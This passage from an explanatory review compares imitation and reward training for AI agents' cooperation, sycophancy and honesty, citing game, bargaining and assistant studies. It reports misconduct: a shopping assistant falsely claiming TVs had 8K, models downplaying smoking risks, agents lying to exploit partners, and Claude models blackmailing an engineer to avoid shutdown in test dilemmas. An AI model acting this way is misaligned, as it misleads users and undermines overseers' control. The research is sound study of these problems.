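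In a second version, soups made only with tomatoes earned double. One of the recorded players knew about the bonus and the other did not, so the recordings included attempts to influence a partner. The researchers trained an agent to estimate its partner's current strategy from recent moves. It learned to block people on their way to the onions, and to stop once they went for the tomatoes. It scored higher with people than both a clone and an ordinary offline agent did. All the agents scored about the same with a scripted partner that always chose onions, which suggests that this agent's advantage with people came from changing what they did.

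Teams also earned more in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100, but this is weaker evidence of influence, since no soup is ready when a game starts. The comparison with the clones is more useful. They were trained on the same recordings and had no live practice either, so the reward made the difference. Once recordings show how people react, an algorithm can work out which reactions lead to more reward.

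In early experiments, Williams and colleagues fine-tuned the model to copy its own best-rated conversations, and it learned similar harmful behaviour, though more slowly and less reliably. Although this training step was imitation, users' approval determined which conversations the model imitated. In these studies, how the training selects behaviour matters most, whether or not the agent meets a partner. Live or simulated contact also lets the agent try a new tactic on a user and see whether it works.

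### Rewarding the outcome

One alternative is to reward the result of the help instead of the user's opinion of it. CollabLLM's training did this in part, by scoring the finished document, and real users were more satisfied and worked faster. The final stage of OLMo-3-7B's training rewarded the model when a check showed its work was correct. The model was already sycophantic, and it gave in to users about as often after this stage as before.

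Rewarding outcomes also doesn't stop an agent from influencing people. Hong and colleagues' agent got in people's way because that improved the score, which benefited the whole team. But they warn that an agent with the wrong goal could use the same skill to make people worse off. The assistance game is meant to avoid this by keeping the agent uncertain about what the person wants.

### Asking for a judgement after the consequences

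Many outcomes are hard to score automatically, but people can judge them once they know what happened. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compare two quantities that an assistant might learn to increase:

E[*U*(*s*)] with *s* drawn from *b*, and E[*U*(*s*)] with *s* drawn from *P*.

Here *U*(*s*) is how well things turn out for the user if the facts are *s*, *b* is the user's beliefs after the conversation, and *P* is a separate prediction made without seeing the conversation. An assistant can raise the first quantity just by making the user too optimistic, but it can raise the second only by helping the user make a better choice. The method needs only a simulated outcome. Errors in the simulation give the assistant no reason to lie, because nothing it says can change them.

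The researchers tested this with a shopping assistant that knew the products' features and prices. A language model played the customer and provided the feedback used in training. When it rated the assistant straight after the conversation, customer satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit to the customer fell. In one example, the assistant claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer needed, though neither did. An assistant trained on ratings given after the customer learned whether the purchase met their needs said that none of the televisions had 8K resolution.

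Two hundred people then used one of the two assistants. They rated it from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met a stated requirement. The benefit was −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price:

| Feedback used in training | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | Benefit | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
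| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so they alone would have given a company no reason to prefer the honest assistant. This is good evidence for delayed judgement where the outcome is quick and clear. But people chose from a fixed set of questions and received prewritten replies. Whether a television has the right resolution is also easy to settle, whereas career advice may take years to prove good or bad.

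Collecting ratings after a short delay can even reward bad advice. In another of Williams and colleagues' tasks, users asked whether to try something risky, such as smoking or gambling. Those who tried it had a good experience at first and gave higher ratings later in the conversation, before the harm appeared, so the model learned to play down the dangers. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, but did not say how long it would wait before measuring it.

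### Staying close to a reference policy

Developers can also penalise an agent for moving too far from a reference policy they already trust, as human-regularised learning does in Hanabi. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) explains why this should help. An imperfect reward may track the true reward well in the situations the reference policy usually meets, but fail in unusual situations that an agent reaches only by pursuing the imperfect reward. The paper defines reward hacking as pursuing the imperfect reward and earning less true reward than the reference policy.

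In a test with language models, a small reward model provided the imperfect reward, and a larger one stood in for the true reward. The reference policy scored 16.37. Training without a penalty cut the score to 9.16, while training with the usual KL penalty raised it to 16.81. An alternative, the χ² penalty, grows faster when the agent does something the reference policy rarely does. If the agent makes a reply 100 times as likely, that reply contributes ln 100, or about 4.6, to the average that makes up the KL penalty, and 99 to the average for the χ² penalty. Training with the χ² penalty raised the score to 16.94, which is within the margin of error of the KL result. Both penalties prevented the drop, but neither improved much on the reference policy. The test measured the general quality of replies, not sycophancy.

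An agent that stays close to its reference policy at each step may still end up far from it over a long interaction. In a simulation of diabetes care, an agent learned to give slightly less insulin each time because the reward counted its cost. Each choice stayed close to the reference policy's, but the patient's blood sugar drifted far outside the healthy range. Penalising the agent for acting differently from the reference policy did not improve on that policy's results, but penalising it for reaching different situations improved on them considerably. A chatbot that agrees a little more readily at each turn could cause a similar drift in a user's beliefs.

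A distance penalty also preserves the reference policy's habits. In the worked example, a strong penalty keeps the model's rate of agreement near 20% but can't bring it lower. Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower correction, which subtracts a fixed amount from the reward whenever a reply endorses a false belief. In the example, subtracting 0.41 exactly cancels the raters' bias and leaves the rest of the reward unchanged. They report that Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy in 2024 by subtracting a similar signal when choosing among several replies. Nobody has yet tested the exact correction in a full training run. The correction needs a program that can recognise even implied agreement, and a model in training could learn to exploit that program's mistakes.

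## Cooperation when interests conflict or the setting changes

The agents lost nothing by cooperating in Overcooked, Hanabi and Minecraft, but a player who cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma gives up points. Suppose the two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

An agent that learns from reward in ten-round games with a human model will pick up different habits from different models. If the model always cooperates, the best response is to defect every time, which earns 50 points against 30 for steady cooperation. If the model instead plays tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying the agent's last move, steady cooperation still earns 30 but steady defection earns only 14. The best response is then to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, when the partner can no longer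 retaliate, for 32 points. If nobody knows which round will be the last, the agent can't time its defection to avoid retaliation. As long as the chance of another round is at least two in three, it can do no better with this partner than cooperate every time.

An agent with a memory can also test its partner. In the ten-round game, it can defect in the first round and cooperate in the second. If the partner doesn't retaliate, the agent defects from then on and scores 48. If the partner retaliates, the agent keeps cooperating until the last round and scores 31, only 1 point less than without the test. Testing raises the agent's average score unless more than about 94% of partners retaliate. Practice with varied partners made agents better teammates in the cooking games, but here it would teach an agent to look for people it can exploit.

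A clone has no such incentive. If it copies people who reciprocate, and the recordings include some betrayals, it will reciprocate too, and it will cooperate in the last round about as often as they did. But if the recordings contain only pairs who always cooperated, we can't predict how it will respond to a betrayal.

### Repeated games with people

In *Cooperating with Machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2017) tested an algorithm called S# by having it play games of this kind with people. S# learns from reward during the game itself, without imitating anyone or training at length beforehand. It first works out a set of possible strategies from the game's rules, and it keeps an estimate of the average payoff it can get. It considers only strategies that could reach that payoff and, where possible, fit its partner's latest proposal. It follows one of these for several rounds, then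 revises the estimate based on what it earned.

In the main study, 66 people played the Prisoner's Dilemma and two other games without knowing whether their partner was a person or S#. When the players could not communicate, neither human pairs nor human-S# pairs cooperated often. When they could choose from a fixed list of messages, mutual cooperation doubled in both. S# did about as well with people as people did with each other, although it made more threats and gave less praise.

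Two copies of S# cooperated much more than two people did. Many people defected after cooperation was established, which almost always lowered their own payoff, and a sizeable share broke promises. S# rarely did either. Crandall and colleagues estimated that pairs of people would have done nearly as well as pairs of S# if they had been equally loyal and honest. An agent that faithfully imitated these participants would presumably have broken promises too. However, the researchers built much of S#'s good conduct into it by choosing the kinds of strategy it could use and tying its messages to its plans. Its success therefore doesn't show that reward alone would produce the same habits.

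### Alliances in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a harder test because players need allies but only one can win. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. Everyone moves at once, and a unit can support another player's unit in an attack or a defence. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to propose alliances through their moves.

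Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, trained an agent to imitate players from more than 150,000 human games, then trained it further by self-play. The agent beat the popular rule-based programs both before and after self-play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, report that the self-play training made the agent stronger among other self-play agents but weaker among agents trained to imitate people.

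Bakhtin and colleagues' own agents, both called Diplodocus, learned by self-play with a penalty for straying from a clone. The penalty varied in strength during practice, so the agents met players who stuck closely to human habits and others who cared more about winning. In the tournament, each game had one agent and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. Sixty-two people took part, and each agent played 50 games. A player's score in a drawn game depends on the square of the number of centres it holds, and the seven scores add up to 100%, so an average player would get about 14%:

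| Agent | Training | Average score with people | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play, kept closer to the clone | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play, allowed to stray further | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best response to a clone | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so the tournament results don't clearly separate the Diplodocus agents from BRBot. All three did much better than DORA, which suggests that human data helped a lot. But starting from a clone was not enough by itself. In games against a mix of other programs, an agent that began as a clone and continued with ordinary self-play scored 15%, hardly better than DORA's 13%, while the two Diplodocus agents scored 28% and 29%. No plain clone played in the tournament, so we can't tell from it whether copying alone would have made a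 worse ally than copying plus reward.

Because a high score could come from loyal alliances or well-timed betrayals, Bakhtin and colleagues asked three expert players to study a sample of games without knowing which agent was which. The experts thought DORA was a poor ally. It started conflicts with several neighbours at once, and one expert noted that it didn't account for vindictiveness. BRBot offered support to nearly everyone, sometimes even helping other players take its own centres, perhaps because the clone it practised with had responded well to such offers.

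All three experts would have preferred to cooperate with one of the Diplodocus agents, but they disagreed about which. One praised Diplodocus-High for letting weak allies survive when its units could easily have taken their centres, while another said the same agent put little effort into cooperation. Diplodocus-Low sent clear signals and supported its allies, but one expert found that it seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn. These are opinions based on seven games per agent for each expert. Still, letting weak allies survive is the kind of behaviour that would indicate a cooperative disposition, since the agent gave up an easy gain.

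### When reward training removes cooperation

Language models start these games with habits learned from human text and from their training as assistants. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested whether those habits survive reward training in three two-player games. One was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with its name removed and the choices relabelled A and B to make the models less likely to recognise it. At first, models from several families earned more than they would have from mutual defection. They then trained against copies of themselves, with each copy rewarded for its own payoff, and moved towards defecting every time.

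Another of the games, Trust-and-Split, requires conversation. In each round, each player gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other player values it at 1. They exchange messages and then propose at the same time how many coins each should get. Over many rounds, both do best if they report their hands truthfully and give all the coins to whoever values them more. After ordinary reward training, the models reported their hands honestly but still asked for all the coins.

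The obvious remedy is to reward both players for their combined payoff. The resulting agents cooperated almost perfectly with each other but were easy to exploit. Piche and colleagues had better results with a method called Advantage Alignment, which changes how strongly training reinforces each action. Ordinary training uses *A*ₜ, the amount by which the agent's payoff after its action at turn *t* exceeded what it could have expected. Advantage Alignment uses

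*A*ₜ + βγ*B*ₜ · Σₖ γᵗ⁻ᵏ*A*ₖ,

where *B*ₜ is the same quantity for the partner, the sum runs over earlier turns *k*, γ makes older turns count for less and β sets the weight of the added term.

Suppose that sharing costs the agent 1 point and brings the partner 3, and that βγ is 0.5. If the agent has done well lately, so that the sum is 1, sharing gets a value of −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 and becomes more likely. If the agent has done badly and the sum is −1, the value is −2.5 and sharing becomes less likely. The agent thus learns to help partners when things have been going well between them and to stop when they haven't. The average payoffs per round in Trust-and-Split were:

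| What training rewarded | With a partner trained the same way | With a greedy partner |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Both players' payoffs combined | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Own payoff, with Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 |

The researchers also trained new agents to get as much as they could from a fixed partner. Against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI set to reason only briefly, the new agent learned to lie about which hand wins and took a growing share. Against an Advantage Alignment agent, it found no better strategy than cooperating. This is a stricter test than a game with a stranger, because the new agent had many attempts to find a weakness in its partner.

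The method isn't reliable yet. Two of the eight training runs produced greedy agents, and training failed completely on a model from another family. The Advantage Alignment agents also took some advantage of partners who cooperated unconditionally. No people took part, and no model learned by copying reciprocal players, so the study doesn't test whether imitation would have worked as well. It does show that ordinary reward training can remove a model's existing cooperative habits.

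Reasoning before acting may have a similar effect. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) put GPT-4o in a one-shot public goods game, in which four players decide whether to contribute to a shared pot. The model contributed less often when the prompt made it reason in more steps or reconsider its decision. This experiment changed the prompt and not the training, so it is only tentative evidence about models that are trained to reason using rewards.

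### Copying and reward in bargaining

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) compared the two training methods in sequence and found the opposite. In its trading task, a buyer has a secret maximum price and a seller has a secret minimum. If the maximum is higher, the difference is a surplus that they can divide by agreeing on a price. Otherwise they should not trade.

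The researchers trained two sizes of the open model Qwen3 to copy negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1. They then trained them with reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1, and tested every version against both GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, which was not used in training. Copying made the models much tougher negotiators. As a buyer facing o3-mini, the smaller model captured 11.2% of the surplus in completed deals before training and 36.1% after copying. The larger model, as a seller, held out so firmly that its rate of agreement with o3-mini fell from 94.5% to 41.0%, even though every negotiation had a price that would have suited both sides.

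Reward training then undid both changes. The smaller buyer's share fell back to 11.6%, and the larger seller reached agreement 95.5% of the time. Bergemann and colleagues trace this to the reward. A good deal earned points for the share of the surplus captured, while walking away and selling at a loss both earned none, so the model had no reason to refuse bad deals. When no profitable deal was possible, the smaller seller made a losing deal with o3-mini in 4% of cases before training, 0.25% after copying and 6.5% after reward training.

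In this experiment, the copied strategy carried over to an unfamiliar opponent, and reward made the agent more accommodating, sometimes to its own disadvantage. In Piche and colleagues' games, reward made agents greedier. Both results follow from what the reward counted, so they don't suggest that reward training generally produces one kind of character. The bargaining models copied another model, DeepSeek-R1, so they may have picked up its toughness rather than that of human negotiators.

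A different reward can teach an agent to bargain hard. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model using the economic result of each negotiation as the reward. In tests on new cases, the model captured more than twice the surplus of much larger models, including a version of GPT-5.4, and it kept its advantage against stronger opponents and hostile characters it had not met in training. This is strong evidence that a skill learned from reward can transfer to new partners, but the skill here is getting a good price, and an agent could have it and still be an unpleasant partner in a long relationship.

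### Social role-play

The SOTOPIA environment covers a wider range of situations, including persuasion, negotiation and working together. Two language models play characters with private goals, and another model scores the conversation. An earlier system, SOTOPIA-π, learned by imitating GPT-4o's conversations and then the best of its own. *Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) also started with a model trained to imitate GPT-4o, but then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

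Their reward had to deal with the fact that a single remark may matter only much later. GPT-4o therefore read each finished conversation and judged how much every remark had contributed to the outcome. If *G* is the score for the whole conversation and *c*ₜ is the contribution of the remark at turn *t*, between 0 and 1, the reward is

*r*ₜ = *G* · *c*ₜ.

A reward model then learned to predict these values from the conversation up to that point. The researchers did this separately for reaching the goal, maintaining the relationship and learning new information, and averaged the three. On the hardest scenarios, with a clone as the partner, the scores were:

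| Training | Reaching the goal | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 6.76 | 2.49 |
| SOTOPIA-π | 6.84 | 2.41 |
| Reward for the goal only | 7.21 | 2.49 |
| Reward for the relationship only | 7.24 | 3.61 |
| Sotopia-RL, all three rewards | 7.81 | 3.41 |

Rewarding only the goal brought the agent closer to its goal but did not improve the relationship, while rewarding only the relationship improved both. Reward training therefore doesn't necessarily harm relationships, but it may not improve them unless they are part of the reward. When GPT-4o judged each remark without seeing how the conversation ended, reward training was no better than cloning, and the agents scored 6.69 for reaching the goal.

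Yu and colleagues report that the improvement held with five different partner models and five different judges. Human raters also scored Sotopia-RL above SOTOPIA-π, but by a smaller margin, 5.89 to 5.41. They scored the version rewarded for the goal alone almost as high as Sotopia-RL, at 5.80. The raters judged conversations between models, so the experiment doesn't show how the agent would treat a person. An agent can also reach a private goal without cooperating. Yu and colleagues point out that a misleading claim can help a negotiator succeed.

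Games with hidden roles, such as Werewolf and Avalon, involve deceiving opponents. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) found that rewarding a model only for winning did not reliably improve its play. In Werewolf, its average reward rose to about 0.88 during training but ended near 0.38. Rewards for narrower skills worked better. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 55% to 78% at identifying Avalon players' teams, and models also learned to sway other players' votes when rewarded directly for doing so. An agent needs to read others to know whom to trust, but it can use the same skill to decide whom to target. The study did not compare this training with imitation.

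### Do trained habits carry over to new situations?

Some researchers expect reward training to transfer better in general. The best-known evidence comes from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model on two tasks and then changed the rules. In one, the model had to combine four playing cards into a sum that makes 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10, and in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. In the other, it followed directions through a city, first with compass directions such as "north" and then with relative ones such as "left". The prompt stated the new rule each time. The results under the new rules were:

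| Task | Before further training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The navigation figures are the share of individual steps that were correct. Training the model to copy more answers made it perform worse under a new rule in every case, while reward training made it perform better. Both methods started from the same model and used the same amount of computing power, so the comparison is fairer than most in this field.

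None of it concerns cooperation, however, because the tasks have no partner and a program checks every answer. During reward training, the model also saw the checker's response and could try again. With ten attempts at each problem, its success under the new card rule rose by about 6 percentage points, but with a single attempt it rose by only 0.5 points. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from practice at correcting mistakes. People in a new social setting seldom say which rule has changed, and they may never tell the agent that it got something wrong.

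The contrast in the title is also too simple. Reward training failed completely when Chu and colleagues left out the initial round of fine-tuning, because the model's answers were too disorganised to score. It also couldn't fix a model that had already been trained to copy too many examples. Part of the gap between the two methods may come from the examples used for fine-tuning, and *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes to narrow it by filtering them.

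*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that the content of the examples matters. The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude models in fictional dilemmas where misconduct would help them reach a goal. In one, a model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI had behaved well cut misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the responses it learned to copy also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

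In an even less similar set of examples, a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice. Training on about 3 million tokens (word fragments) of this advice improved the model as much as training on roughly 85 million tokens of dilemmas like the test. The model trained on advice also did better in a separate, broader audit of its behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. As a final step, Claude had rewritten each piece to agree more closely with its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%.

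In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. This training is still imitation, but the text explains why a character acts as it does, whereas Chu and colleagues' model had copied answers that fitted a single rule.

Kutasov and colleagues ran most of these experiments with supervised training because it was quicker, and report similar effects from training on the same prompts with suitable rewards. Variety helped reward training too. Behaviour in the dilemmas improved faster when the practice conversations included tool descriptions and more varied instructions, even though the model never needed the tools.

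These results are only suggestive about cooperation. The dilemmas resemble the Prisoner's Dilemma in that the model must give up its goal to behave well, but there is no partner who might reciprocate or take advantage. Language models wrote the text, so the results also don't show what copying people would do. The benefits lasted through later reward training, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour and so pushed in the same direction. In Piche and colleagues' games, the reward favoured defection, and defection replaced the models' cooperative habits. Neither study tested whether a model that had learned the reasons for cooperating would keep cooperating longer under such a reward.
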